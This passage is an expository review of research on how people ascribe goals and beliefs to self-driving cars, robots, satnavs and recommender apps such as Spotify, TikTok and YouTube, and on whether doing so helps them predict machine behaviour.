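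The counterfactual question may be part of the reason. The writers were asked to imagine a different scene and told that the car's new actions needn't be the best ones. That isn't really a request to explain what the car did, but the raters judged the answers as explanations of what it did. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest another reason. Their question called for counterfactuals like "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped," which gives the cause of the stop but not its purpose. A counterfactual like "If the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians" makes the purpose obvious.

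In earlier experiments by other researchers, counterfactual explanations satisfied people more than other kinds did and helped them predict the system better. One of those systems was a simple program that judged whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. Gyevnar and colleagues think that people may treat a self-driving car as an agent and so want its reasons, whereas they can understand the alcohol program as a rule. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their questions and explanations, so comparing them doesn't show whether the type of machine caused the different results.

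Another of the ratings gives better evidence for goals. The raters also scored how far each answer dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions. This score predicted the quality score better than similar scores for other road users' actions and for the road layout or traffic laws, even for answers to the mechanistic and counterfactual questions. But the same person gave both scores to the same answer, so someone who liked an answer may have scored it higher on everything.

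The raters also scored whether each explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. The type of question hardly affected these scores. Answers to the goal question scored 0.04 higher than answers to the counterfactual one, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Answers that seemed to mention goals again scored highest, but the same caveat applies.

Labelling the car "self-driving" made no detectable difference to the quality or goal content of writers' answers. The data were about fifty times more probable if the label had no effect than if it had one. However, only the writers were split by label, and the quality and trust questions printed in the paper all refer to a self-driving car. People evidently write about a self-driving car's purposes as readily as an ordinary car's, but the experiment didn't test whether a listener would be equally happy with such an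 explanation for a human driver and for a machine.

Gyevnar and colleagues also point out that people mention purposes without being asked. Of the 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38%) contained phrases such as "in order to", "to let" or "wait to". This figure probably overestimates how often people ascribe goals spontaneously. The most common of these phrases was "wait to", and saying that a car waited for pedestrians to cross may only mean that it stood still until they had crossed. The people writing the descriptions also already knew the car's destination, and another question about the same clip asked about its goal.

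Raters judged that 73% of the answers to the last three questions combined at least two types of explanation. For example, a writer might say that the car saw the crossing, which is a cause, and stopped to let people cross, which is a purpose. Mixing the two makes sense for someone supervising a car, who needs to know both what it has detected and what it is trying to do.

Gyevnar and colleagues measured how good the explanations seemed and did not ask anyone to predict what the car would do next. They say it remains open whether goal-based explanations help people make such predictions. They also warn that after a crash, a company could use these explanations to draw attention away from its designers by describing the car as if a human had been driving. The experiment did not measure blame or responsibility, so it provides no evidence on whether this would work.

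### Cars without drivers and a robot named Ellis

Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, compared how people interpret the behaviour of cars with and without a human driver. They showed 49 people, most of them recruited on a Swedish university campus, pictures with short captions of a car in eight situations, such as giving way at a crossing. Twenty-six people saw a driver behind the wheel, and 23 saw nearly identical pictures with no driver. Participants rated, on a scale from one to seven, how intentional the car's behaviour was and how plausible each of seven causes was, including a conscious goal, an uncontrollable event and a personality trait.

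The two groups gave similar answers on average. They rated the behaviour as intentional to almost the same degree (4.3 with a driver and 4.4 without). The paper reports no significant difference in 55 of 58 comparisons of how they rated the causes, although seven causes for eight situations would make 56 comparisons. The lack of significant differences is limited evidence of similarity, because a study with groups this small can reliably detect only large differences, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations or more.

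People also disagreed about the driverless car in ways the averages don't show. Petrovych and colleagues measured agreement within each group on a scale where one is perfect. They found agreement of 0.96 on how intentional the behaviour was when the car had a driver, and 0.80 when it didn't. Agreement on whether something in the car's surroundings had caused its behaviour dropped from 0.64 to about zero. This could matter on a real street, where each pedestrian has to rely on their own judgement, not the average opinion, when deciding whether to step out.

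Six of the 23 people in the driverless group did not report noticing that the car had no driver. If they assumed it had one, their ratings would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Mixing people who noticed with people who didn't could also explain some of the disagreement.

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, had already used this method to compare a person with a human-shaped robot. Of their 90 students, 47 saw pictures of a woman called Ellis in a kitchen, and the other 43 saw a robot with the same name. Ellis's actions included mopping the floor, making a fantastic cake, burning a cake, breaking a glass and lying about having cooked the dinner. The average ratings of how intentional the actions were were again practically equal, at 4.1 for the woman and 4.2 for the robot. The students thought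 the robot had slightly less control over its actions. They rated the causes of the woman's and the robot's actions similarly in 46 of 58 comparisons, and nine of the twelve differences concerned goals or personality traits.

Oddly, the students found it more plausible that the robot had a conscious goal in burning the cake (2.3 out of seven) than that the woman did (1.4). The same was true of breaking a glass. Both cake ratings are low, so few people thought the robot meant to burn it. The paper is inconsistent about whether the robot's undesirable behaviour seemed more or less intentional than the woman's. Its averages imply about 3.3 for the robot and 2.9 for the woman, which fits "more intentional", but the difference was not statistically significant.

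Petrovych and colleagues found a clearer difference in the same direction. People rated undesirable behaviour as more intentional when the car had no driver (3.7) than when it had one (3.0). Perhaps people expect a machine to make fewer mistakes, so an accident looks more like something it was meant to do. Neither research team tested this explanation or asked people whom they would blame.

The kitchen study varied whether the actor was human, but even the robot was human-like, with a human shape and a name. In the captions, Ellis also "lies", "is happy" and "is frustrated", which attributes a mental life to the robot before anyone has rated it. A student who accepted the caption would naturally rate a lie as intentional. The car study is therefore more informative about machines that don't look like people, despite having fewer participants.

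### Choosing between two descriptions

In 2019, Marchesi and colleagues published the InStance test, a questionnaire that makes people choose between a mental and a mechanical description. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, calls it perhaps the most advanced questionnaire of its kind. It has 34 short stories about a humanoid robot named iCub, each told in three photographs. In one story, iCub is playing cards with a man. When the man looks away, iCub leans towards his cards and then sits back. Participants move a slider between "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at opponent's cards" and a sentence saying that it lost its balance for a moment. The score runs from 0 for the fully mechanical description to 100 for the fully mental one.

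The designers tried to make both descriptions fit the photographs equally well. Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, give the example of a story in which iCub receives three coins and looks at them, described either as thinking it deserves more or as counting. The questionnaire has no direct question about whether iCub has a mind, and people can answer it without knowing Dennett's terms.

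On average, the answers leaned towards the mechanical side. In the kitchen study, people rated a robot's behaviour as about as intentional as a woman's, but the two results don't necessarily conflict because the studies measured different things. People rating Ellis used separate scales, so they could give high marks to both a goal and an uncontrollable event, whereas moving the slider towards one description moves it away from the other. Most of the driving explanations that Gyevnar and colleagues collected were mixtures, so the slider forces a choice that people often avoid when they write freely. A slider left in the middle is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that both descriptions seem right, that neither does, or that the person doesn't know.

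The wording of the two descriptions also matters. In another story, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. In the mental description, iCub understood that she wanted the ball, and in the mechanical one, it tracked her hand movements. Datteri objects that tracking a hand requires some internal record of where the hand is, so a person who picks the mechanical description may still be crediting the robot with a state that is about something. Someone who says that iCub was trying to cheat may also think of the attempt as the output of a mechanism. Some of the mental descriptions are also surprising in themselves, since a person might readily say that a robot is trying to pick up a cup but find it far-fetched that it tries to cheat at cards.

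### What the answers are evidence of

Researchers can use a well-designed questionnaire to learn which descriptions of a machine people find acceptable, and whether their answers change with a different machine, label or wording of the question. Because everyone answers the same items, researchers can also compare groups, which is difficult with open interviews. This method is enough to establish that many people will readily describe a driverless car as acting for a purpose.

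These studies don't establish what people think while dealing with a machine. Schellen and Wykowska point out that people who judge a picture or a written story are considering the behaviour in the abstract, not reacting to it. A passenger whose car brakes suddenly has no time to compare seven possible causes. People's answers may also differ from what they do, as happened in a survey of satnav users. The InStance test also shows only one robot, so its results may not hold for robots that look different, let alone for cars.

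Other measures also have problems. In one experiment that Schellen and Wykowska describe, mobile rubbish bins rolled towards litter, twisted and bowed, and children often put the litter in them. The researchers inferred that the children had attributed an intention to the bins, but the children could also have thought that this was how the game worked. Another team treated people's feeling that a robot had deceived them as a sign that they attributed intentions to it.

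A third team had people watch a motorised chair and choose which of Dennett's three stances they had taken towards it. People more often chose the intentional stance when the chair reacted to them than when it moved in a regular cycle. This result is useful because the researchers varied the chair's behaviour rather than how human it looked. But it relies on people reporting their own reasoning, which they often do poorly.

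In 2022, Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke reviewed 155 studies of how people attribute mental states to robots. Researchers had used many names for the topic, including "mind perception", "theory of mind", "anthropomorphism" and "intentional stance". The reviewers suggested that these all referred to the same phenomenon and recommended calling it "attribution". A single name makes the studies easier to find, but it can hide the difference between mind perception and goal ascription.

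### Saying it without believing it

The word "attribution" is ambiguous. In 2025, Datteri complained that researchers infer attributions too directly from what people say or tick. He doubts that people can attribute mental states without any commitment to their existence, and on his analysis, attributing a desire to a robot vacuum cleaner means believing that it has one. Someone who says that it wants to go to the kitchen may only be talking as if it did, and researchers usually can't tell the difference from a questionnaire.

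Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, asked people directly what they believed. In a pilot study with 66 Swedish speakers, 71% chose the statement that today's robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, 24% said they didn't know, and 5% (three people) said robots have them. Fewer participants, 52%, said that robots could never have thoughts and intentions, while 18% said they could. The participants then considered 15 statements about the nature of thinking, such as whether it requires a nervous system, and answered the second question again. Nearly all gave the same answer.

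These figures make it unlikely that most people who describe a car's goals literally believe it has a mind. They aren't proof, because the participants in the driving studies did not answer this question and the pilot was about robots in general. The pilot also asked about "thoughts and intentions" together, and a person might well deny that a car has thoughts while accepting that it is trying to reach a destination.

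Thellman and Ziemke wrote that they knew of no evidence that people's beliefs about whether a robot's mental states are real affect how well they predict its behavior. Datteri replied that this lack of evidence is a good reason to look for it.

### Wanting to recharge and going to the charger

Datteri's 2026 objection matters more for prediction. Taking the intentional stance means assuming that a system is rational as well as ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Datteri argues that studies of people's attitudes to robots test only whether people ascribe beliefs and desires. The InStance test can show whether people say that iCub wants something, but not whether they expect it to choose a sensible way of getting it.

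Rationality matters here because a desire alone doesn't predict anything. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery thinks that it wants to recharge and that it believes its charger is in the kitchen. To conclude that it will head for the kitchen, she needs some assumption about how its beliefs and desires lead to movement. She may assume that it will do whatever is most rational. Or she may assume only that it follows a fixed rule, such as turning towards the room where it believes the charger is whenever it wants to recharge. In the second case, she would be using mental words without taking the intentional stance. Datteri suggests that many people may think of robots this way, since they know that robots are designed machines, but says that researchers would have to test this.

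The two assumptions lead to the same prediction until something unusual happens. If somebody shuts the kitchen door and the robot's map shows a second charger in the hall, an owner who expects the robot to act rationally will predict that it goes to the hall. An owner who expects it to follow the rule for the kitchen will predict that it bumps against the door until its battery runs out. Both would agree that it wants to recharge, and both could give the same answers on a questionnaire about its desires.

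The driving studies have the same gap. The raters scored how much an explanation dealt with the car's goals, and the students in Sweden scored how plausible a conscious goal was as a cause. Nobody asked them whether the car would find another way to reach its goal if the first was blocked. A pedestrian may be sure that a car wants to avoid hitting her and still step back, because she doubts that it will act sensibly in an unfamiliar situation.

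Dennett never defined rationality exactly, which makes it harder to test for. Datteri thinks researchers could start with a narrow definition, such as taking the shortest path around obstacles, and perhaps adapt the experiments in which babies expected a moving shape to take the most efficient path. In a version for adults, researchers could show participants a self-driving car that swings out around a parked van, then remove the van and ask them to draw the path the car will take next.

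## How people talk about satnavs and recommenders in daily use

Drivers talk about their satnavs, and sometimes to them, without researchers asking them to. For *Life on the Road* (2018), Large and Burnett surveyed British drivers about how they treated their satnavs and recorded what a few families and colleagues said in the car. The survey gave little sign that drivers treated the device as a person, but the recordings contained many examples of them doing so.

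The survey's 285 respondents, four fifths of them men, all regularly used a satnav with spoken directions. Sixty-six (23%) said they would give the device a name, such as Bossy Betty or Sat Nag. Respondents generally said they wouldn't praise it for doing well, though they were more likely to tell it off for a mistake. Most also heard some personality in the voice, but Large and Burnett point out that high ratings for sounding human may only mean that designers had copied human voices well.

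Fourteen people made the recordings themselves while using a satnav on trips they were making anyway, including a drive to a business meeting, a family shopping trip and two family holidays. They collected more than thirteen hours of talk. They said goodbye to the satnav, apologised to it for stopping to rest and congratulated it when they arrived. One person, who felt the device had nagged them through a forest, told it, "That was a bad thing, Jane." Another, when it gave the direction they had wanted earlier, concluded, "He obviously heard what I said." This credited the device with far more awareness than it had, but nobody else in the car seemed to find any of this odd.

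### Why the survey and the recordings disagree

Large and Burnett tentatively attribute the difference to the known biases of questionnaires. A simpler explanation may be that some people hadn't noticed the habit. One respondent wrote that they realised how often they talked to the device only when they filled in the survey. Others may have been embarrassed. Women reported more of this behaviour in themselves than men did, yet they found it less acceptable in other people.

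The survey covered deliberate acts such as naming and praising, while the recordings also captured passing remarks like "It still thinks we're in Beeston", which few drivers would remember afterwards or count as treating a machine like a person. The survey counted people, but Large and Burnett give examples from the recordings without reporting how many of the 14 made such remarks or how often, so a few talkative people could have made most of them.

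Some of the talk may have been for the benefit of the passengers. Large and Burnett say that the habit didn't depend on who was in the car, but every group they describe had at least two people, so the recordings offer little evidence of how people talk when they drive alone.

The recordings are better evidence of how people talk, though the survey gives a better idea of how many would go as far as choosing a name. Neither establishes what the speakers believed. Large and Burnett raise the possibility that the words were merely convenient, as when people say that a computer has caught a virus. Their data are also from 2010, and since phones can now respond to speech, a driver who says today that her phone heard her may well be right.

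### Useful remarks and misleading ones

Some of these remarks would help a driver predict the satnav. "It still thinks we're in Beeston" ascribes a false belief to the device, much as McCarthy did when he looked for faults in a time-sharing system. Everyone in the car can infer that the next instruction will probably be for a road in Beeston and that they can ignore it. From "She hates it when you come off at the services", they can predict that the device will keep giving instructions to return to the route when the driver leaves the motorway for a break. Both predictions would work just as well for a satnav with no name and no voice. But someone who thinks the satnav heard them may expect to change the route by talking to it.

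Large and Burnett thought people in the cars seemed to assume the satnav shared their motives. They suggest this may be why some accepted its wrong turns as honest mistakes. In one car, the occupants noticed they might be breaking the law and considered parking and walking, but someone said to put your foot down and follow the satnav. Large and Burnett think the voice encouraged this kind of trust, but they had no silent satnav to compare it with. Testing the voice's effect takes an experiment, such as the one described later.

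Telling a satnav off is also different from blaming it instead of a person. None of the remarks that Large and Burnett quote complains about the company that made the device or the map, but nobody had asked the speakers who was at fault. Researchers did ask people that question in a survey on credit and blame, discussed later.

### What the satnav did not know

Following a satnav against one's better judgement can be dangerous. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) collected 158 English-language news reports of serious incidents in which a navigation device or app had played a part. Fifty-two people died. Ninety of the incidents were crashes, 31 left people stranded and 25 were long detours. One group of skiers heading for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, ended up 715 km away in a place called Plagne.

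Two researchers with degrees in both geography and computer science checked the reports for a technical cause. In 120 cases, they found enough information to identify one.

| Technical cause | Cases | Share of the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong facts about a road | 64 | 53% |
| *of which* surface, width or other physical features | 30 | 25% |
| *of which* height limit | 17 | 14% |
| Unclear or unsuitable route preference | 18 | 15% |
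| Poor spoken or on-screen instructions | 18 | 15% |
| Wrong destination with a similar name | 8 | 7% |
| Place name linked to the wrong spot | 7 | 6% |
| Missing or wrong roads and other map features | 5 | 4% |

In more than half of these cases, the road was on the map but some fact about it was missing or wrong. Satnavs sent ordinary cars down dirt roads in snow or heavy rain, and lorries towards bridges too low for them.

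Lorry drivers whose satnavs direct them towards low bridges may be right about the satnav's goal and wrong only about its information. A driver who assumes that the satnav wants the quickest route will predict most of its directions correctly, but it can't route him around a low bridge if its map doesn't include the bridge's height.

In another case, a Canadian couple in rural Nevada chose the "shortest path" option, which took them onto a little-maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. The device had optimised for exactly the goal they had selected. Lin and colleagues argue that drivers offered such a choice need enough information to see what it might involve.

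Lin and colleagues' results show where the devices lacked information, but not why drivers trusted them. Their main coding categories included the weather, the road surface, distraction and whether the driver was local. None recorded whether drivers thought of the satnav as wanting or knowing things, so we can't tell whether those who did were more likely to follow it into trouble. One woman who drove into a swamp explained that the satnav had told her to take that road and that she didn't know the area. That is an ordinary reason for relying on directions, and she could have given the same reason for following a friend's handwritten note.

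Drivers from outside the area were involved in 78% of the incidents where the reports gave enough information to tell. People probably use satnavs more when they are away from home, so this figure doesn't prove that strangers to an area trust them more. Journalists may also be more likely to cover fatal accidents, so the shares in the table may not hold for navigation failures in general.

The news reports contain a lot of blame. Witnesses often asked how the driver could have missed that something was wrong. A man who drove the wrong way along an Australian highway for more than 10 km blamed his satnav. Lin and colleagues think it is tempting but wrong to blame users alone, and that researchers have a responsibility to design systems that make such errors less likely.

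### A buddy that watches or a machine to train

Listeners can't see why a music service has recommended a song, so they form folk theories, which are informal accounts of how a system works. Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues studied the folk theories of heavy Spotify users in Costa Rica in *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (2020). They interviewed 30 people and held focus groups with another 22, whom they also asked to draw how Spotify chose music for them.

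Some people drew Spotify as a figure with eyes, arms and legs, and one person gave it their own hair. They called it "my little buddy" or a stalker, and thought it made good recommendations because it watched everything they did. Others drew boxes and circles and described a machine that becomes more precise as listeners give it feedback. Technical training didn't fully explain the split, since some engineers talked about a buddy and some artists about a system. People could also hold both theories.

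The two theories led to different behaviour. People who thought of Spotify as a buddy either went along with its recommendations or resisted them. One man said he couldn't finish a week without listening to the playlist Spotify generated for him and those of three other people. Others ignored the recommendations or kept to their own playlists, especially when unrequested suggestions reminded them that Spotify was monitoring them. People who thought of it as a machine felt obliged to train it. They marked songs they liked, followed artists and played certain music repeatedly so that the system would pick up a pattern.

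Siles and colleagues didn't measure how Spotify responded, so it's unclear whether any of this worked. Users gave conflicting reports. A doctoral student who had spent years deleting songs she disliked said she now got fewer surprises, while another user complained that the recommendations always failed.

Some people who pictured a little man inside the app were still clearly aware of the company behind it. A woman called Maria said of Spotify that "he wants us to be friends because he is making money", which gives the company's motive to the character. An arts student drew a system meant to get people addicted so that they would pay a monthly subscription. By contrast, in Siles and colleagues' analysis, the idea of a trainable machine placed responsibility on users, who had to keep supplying feedback. Someone who thinks this way may well take a bad recommendation as a sign that she has trained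 the machine badly. The study is small and did not measure blame, but it gives a reason to doubt that a mechanical description always keeps people aware of the designers.

In *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories*, Ridley found similar differences among 19 Spotify users in Canada and the United States. Some believed that Spotify followed their choices, some believed that it served its own objectives, and some believed that they and the algorithm worked together. Those who thought it served its own objectives reacted in different ways. One was happy to leave it on "cruise control", another felt there was nothing he could do about it, and a third said that when in doubt Spotify would play whatever "they're being paid to promote".

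Ridley gave the theories names such as "Spotify Decides" and "Spotify Empathizes", so the human-sounding verbs are not evidence of how the users talked. In answer to a survey question, 11 of the 19 users said that algorithms alone made the recommendations, though people also help make them. A listener who believes this won't think to blame an editor for a dull playlist.

It is often hard to tell whether users mean a company or its software. "Spotify" can mean the company, the app or, in conversation, the software that picks the songs. A person who says that Spotify wants to keep her listening may be describing the company's business plan or imagining the software as a person.

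### "The algorithm wants you to"

TikTok has the same ambiguity, although its users also talk about "the algorithm" by itself. The video app opens on the For You page, a stream of videos that the software picks for each user. The actress Natalie Morales posted a TikTok video about finally getting to direct a film after years of rejection, captioned "If you're seeing this the algorithm wants you to follow your dream".

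In *In FYP We Trust*, Cotter, DeCook and colleagues (2022) use this video to introduce what they call algorithmic conspirituality, in which people take a recommendation that feels personal as a kind of cosmic intervention. They also examine three more videos from their own feeds. In one, a woman tells viewers that they asked her to bring them this reminder and should not live in fear. A commenter who had stopped working a month earlier and was worried about money called the timing "immaculate".

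Ascribing this kind of goal is almost useless for prediction, as it is with Dennett's lectern. A user who believes the algorithm wants her to follow her dream can't use that belief to predict which video will come next. The video can seem well timed because its advice is vague enough to suit many people, and those it doesn't suit can scroll on without commenting.

The belief may still affect what people do. Several viewers of Morales's video said they would pursue their dreams, though Cotter and colleagues didn't check whether they did. One commenter on another video took it as proof that the app had been listening to her conversation, and seemed to welcome this. Cotter and colleagues also reproduce a sponsored post that uses the format to promote a shopping sweepstakes. Such a post serves the advertiser's goal, but its wording encourages viewers to think it was meant for them. Cotter and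 colleagues leave open how many people sincerely believe any of this. Some may think only that the software is very good at guessing what they need.

De, Cotter and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever needs to see it, will see it*, interviewed 14 people who make these videos. One religious creator left out hashtags, the labels that help TikTok sort videos. She called this a leap of faith, to see whether God would show the video to the people who needed it. Others used "this is meant for you" to stop people from scrolling on, and one said his videos never did as well without it.

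The creators probably could not tell whether either method worked. They heard from viewers who felt that a video was meant for them, but presumably not from viewers who felt nothing. Nobody compared similar videos with and without the phrase. One creator said that some of his videos got three million views and others 3,000, and that he had no idea why. De and colleagues found the creators through TikTok's search function, which may have favoured people whose videos had already done well.

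Viewers often held the creators responsible for what followed. Some asked one creator to bless things or to send a message that would take care of their finances. When another didn't post for 24 hours, a follower tracked him down and police came to his door to check on him. The creators did criticise TikTok as a company over moderation. One was angry that it had taken down her video while leaving up accounts that copied her. The same group could credit God or the algorithm with choosing who saw a video and still hold the company responsible for removing one, although the company runs both systems.

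### Trying to get rid of unwanted videos

A user with a theory about why an app keeps showing her a certain kind of video can try the remedy it suggests and see whether the videos go away. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they had been trying to avoid, on subjects from weddings to conspiracy theories. The users blamed a single search from long ago, their friends' tastes or whatever was popular that week. Some suspected that they had put the phone down while a video played on a loop. "So it assumes I'm interested," one said.

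This, too, ascribes a false belief to a machine, which suggests correcting the belief with contrary evidence. Nine of the 14 scrolled away from unwanted videos as fast as they could, one of them "so TikTok doesn't get the idea" that they wanted to watch. Four gave extra attention to videos they liked. Two used the "Not Interested" button, which they had found hard to locate. Two others blocked keywords, and those words disappeared from their feeds, but similar videos kept appearing under different words.

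Most of these efforts had little or no success, and one person gave up and deleted the account. Vera and Ghosh call the problem algorithmic persistence and describe it as the algorithm's "perceived unwillingness" to respond. But they recruited people by asking what they were actively trying to avoid, so users who had already got rid of their unwanted videos would have had less reason to volunteer.

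The participants switched freely between "it", "TikTok" and "they". The person who complained about the search said that "they are curating your content", which sounds like a complaint about people at the company. But only one of the 14 contacted TikTok's support staff. The rest tried to change the software's behaviour through the way they used it.

For *Becoming Intimate with Algorithms*, Strecker (2026) interviewed 20 Brazilian users, who had strategies to "train" their feeds. Some felt as if they were sharing a secret with the algorithm, a description that leaves out the company that collects the data.

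### Checking users' theories against the feed

Interviews can't establish whether fast scrolling works, because nobody knows what the user would have seen without it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, avoided this problem by using automated TikTok accounts. They first gave an account an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. The account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos on its For You page, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest.

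The researchers then copied this viewing history onto four new accounts. Over the next 200 videos, two of the accounts skipped every video, while the other two watched any video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested". The researchers ran the whole procedure five times for each topic.

Both methods reduced the number of videos on the topic. The button usually worked better than skipping, even though the accounts that used it had first watched each video, which TikTok treats as a sign of interest. Users who scrolled away quickly were therefore right that this sends a signal, but most had probably chosen the less effective method. Kaplan and colleagues also cite earlier interviews in which users said the button didn't work. The study's results count against that, although the researchers note that a measurable drop may be smaller than users expect.

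In a third stage, one account from each pair went back to watching videos on the topic. The topic soon filled many of these accounts' feeds again, more often when it was cooking or fitness than when it was betting. This may partly explain the frustration that Vera and Ghosh heard about. People are less consistent than scripts, and someone who sometimes watches videos she says she doesn't want may bring the topic back without realising. The experiment didn't test occasional lapses, though, because these accounts watched every video on the topic that they came across.

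Users can also run rough tests. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) describes people who suspect a system of bias, turn their folk theories into hypotheses and test them on the system, alone or in groups. One of Vera and Ghosh's participants similarly noted when they began to follow certain creators and whether their feed changed afterwards. Without a second account for comparison, such a user can't rule out that the feed would have changed anyway.

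*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) comes closest to a direct test, because it measured both what YouTube did and what its users believed. Automated accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then repeatedly used one method to try to remove that topic from their recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" worked best, removing an average of 88% of the recommendations on the topic from the homepage. None of the methods made much difference to the suggestions YouTube displays beside a video.

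In a survey of 300 American users, 44% didn't know the button existed. Most of those who knew about it had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of five. They rated another button, "Don't recommend channel", higher, though it had done worse in the test.

The users may have been right about this. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment by Ricks and McCrosky, in which real users rejected videos and the researchers varied which of YouTube's buttons their click activated. The channel button was best at preventing similar recommendations. Liu and colleagues counted videos on a fixed topic, whereas the field experiment measured how closely new suggestions resembled the rejected video. Someone tired of one channel might reasonably prefer the channel button.

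These tests all examine which signals affect a recommender, and none compares people who say it wants something with people who don't. "It thinks I like weddings" and "watching wedding videos raises the score of similar ones" both imply that skipping wedding videos should reduce how many are recommended. But a user couldn't learn from either description that YouTube has a "Not interested" button in a menu beside each recommendation, or that TikTok's appears when she presses and holds a video.

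## Experiments on whether ascribing mental states improves prediction

To find out whether thinking of a machine as wanting or believing things helps people predict its behaviour, a researcher has to ask them what it will do next and check their answers against what it does. In 2019, Thellman and Ziemke found very few tests of this kind on robots. Earlier studies had instead measured brain activity, trust and people's readiness to call a robot's behaviour intentional. Thellman and Ziemke thought it was arguably beyond dispute that people interpret robots in mental terms, but wrote that the usefulness of doing so "remains largely unassessed".

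That is still mostly true in 2026. Researchers have since tested how well people work out what a robot knows, and have compared people's expectations of a driverless bus with what the bus did. But in none of the experiments described below did researchers tell one group a machine's goal and another group how it works, then compare how well the two groups predicted its behaviour. In his 2026 article on rationality, Datteri still considers the field poorly equipped to analyse how people form expectations about robots.

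### The false-belief task

According to Thellman and Ziemke, a useful experiment must at least measure people's predictions and let the researcher tell that those predictions come from a particular mental state that people ascribed to the robot. They recommend the false-belief task, which Dennett outlined in 1978 in a commentary on whether chimpanzees understand minds. Wimmer and Perner turned it into an experiment in 1983, and psychologists have used it with children since.

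*Theory of Robot Mind* describes a version for children with and without autism, in which the character with the false belief is a robot called Naonao:

1. The robot holds a ball, says that it will put the ball in a box and come back later to look for it, and leaves the room.
2. The experimenter asks the child to take the ball out of the box and hide it in a bag.
3. The child answers two control questions, about where the ball is now and where it was before the robot left.
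4. The child says where the robot will look first when it comes back.

The control questions check that the child has followed the story. The last question tests whether the child predicts the robot's behaviour from what the robot believes, by answering "in the box", or from where the ball actually is, by answering "in the bag".

Without the second step, the experimenter couldn't tell these two children apart, because if the ball had stayed in the box, both would have said that the robot would look there. Chris and Uta Frith pointed out in 1999, in a passage that Thellman and Ziemke quote, that when a belief is true, it's hard to tell whether someone is predicting from the belief or from the facts.

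The robot wants its ball throughout, so the task tests whether people can combine a goal they already know with the right belief. A child could still get the right answer without considering the robot's mind, by using a simple rule such as "it goes back to where it left things".

Asking where a robot will "look" might itself suggest to people that it has beliefs, but a large review of research on children found that the wording of the question made no significant difference to how many succeeded. Researchers who are still worried can avoid the question by recording where people look before the robot acts. Sciutti and colleagues did something similar in 2013 and found that people's eyes moved to the goal of a robot's action before the robot got there. Thellman and Ziemke consider this weaker evidence than the false-belief task because it isn't always clear which glances are predictions.

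### A robot behind a curtain

In *Do You See what I See?* (2020), Thellman and Ziemke carried out their own proposal with 155 adults and videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot. In each video, someone put a ball in one of two baskets in front of the robot. A curtain then blocked the robot's view while the ball went silently into the other basket, and the robot had to point to where the ball was. An eye tracker recorded whether viewers glanced at one of the robot's arms before it moved, which the researchers counted as a prediction. They varied what the robot appeared able to perceive but kept its task the same.

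Thirty people saw a blackout curtain. Of the 13 who glanced at an arm in time, 11 looked at the arm on the old basket's side, so they expected the robot to be fooled as a person would be. Another 30 saw a transparent shower curtain. Four of the ten usable glances went to the old basket and six to the new one, which suggests that these viewers had little idea whether the robot could see through a curtain that they themselves could see through.

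The robot in the videos had no working vision, so the researchers could decide what it could see. They made it unlike a person behind both curtains. It always pointed to the right basket from behind the blackout curtain and to the wrong one from behind the shower curtain. The same 60 people watched this five times, with the ball changing baskets each time.

| Trial | Usable predictions | Correct |
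|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 26% |
| 2 | 22 | 64% |
| 3 | 26 | 73% |
| 4 | 20 | 75% |
| 5 | 26 | 69% |

Most of the improvement came after a single example. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people can "tune in" to a robot's unusual senses by watching it. They may be right, but viewers could also have improved without thinking about its senses. The ball kept changing baskets, so the robot alternated sides, and anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the next answer. A false-belief task should also prevent viewers from succeeding by going by the facts alone, but behind the blackout curtain the robot always pointed to the ball's real position, so a viewer who ignored its beliefs would have got every trial right.

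The researchers also tested whether telling people what a robot can perceive improves their predictions. They showed three videos to 65 new participants, about half of whom first read a sentence about the robot's abilities, for instance that it could see through things that people can't. Those who read the sentences made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63%), and the others made 16 out of 36 (44%). The overall difference was not statistically significant, but in the blackout trial alone the information raised accuracy by a significant 42 percentage points.

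Thellman and Ziemke's data are too sparse to show much about whether verbal information helps, though they infer that it may be of limited value. If each glance counts as an independent observation, the 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from about 4 points worse with the information to 41 points better. The main problem was the eye tracker, which on average yielded a usable glance from only 38% of participants in each trial.

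A further experiment replaced the baskets with containers that made distinctive noises when somebody opened them behind the blackout curtain. All eight usable glances went to the same arm. According to the paper, this means that everyone expected the robot to recognise the sounds and know where the ball had gone. But the paper also reports that the glances went to the left arm, which its own key defines as expecting the robot *not* to have heard. One of these statements must be wrong, so the result doesn't show whether people credit robots with human-like hearing.

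It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to other machines. Thellman and Ziemke think they probably apply, because decades of research have found that people reason about beliefs in much the same way whether the character is a doll, a drawing or a real person. But a child presumably assumes that a doll sees what a person would see, so this research provides little evidence about how people reason about machines with very different senses.

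### Crediting a robot with suspicion

People sometimes credit a robot with more understanding than it has. In an online experiment in Thellman and de Graaf's *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, 155 people watched a man or woman try to trick the robot Pepper by distracting it and moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. Nineteen per cent of the viewers explained Pepper's behaviour by saying it believed the person was deceiving it.

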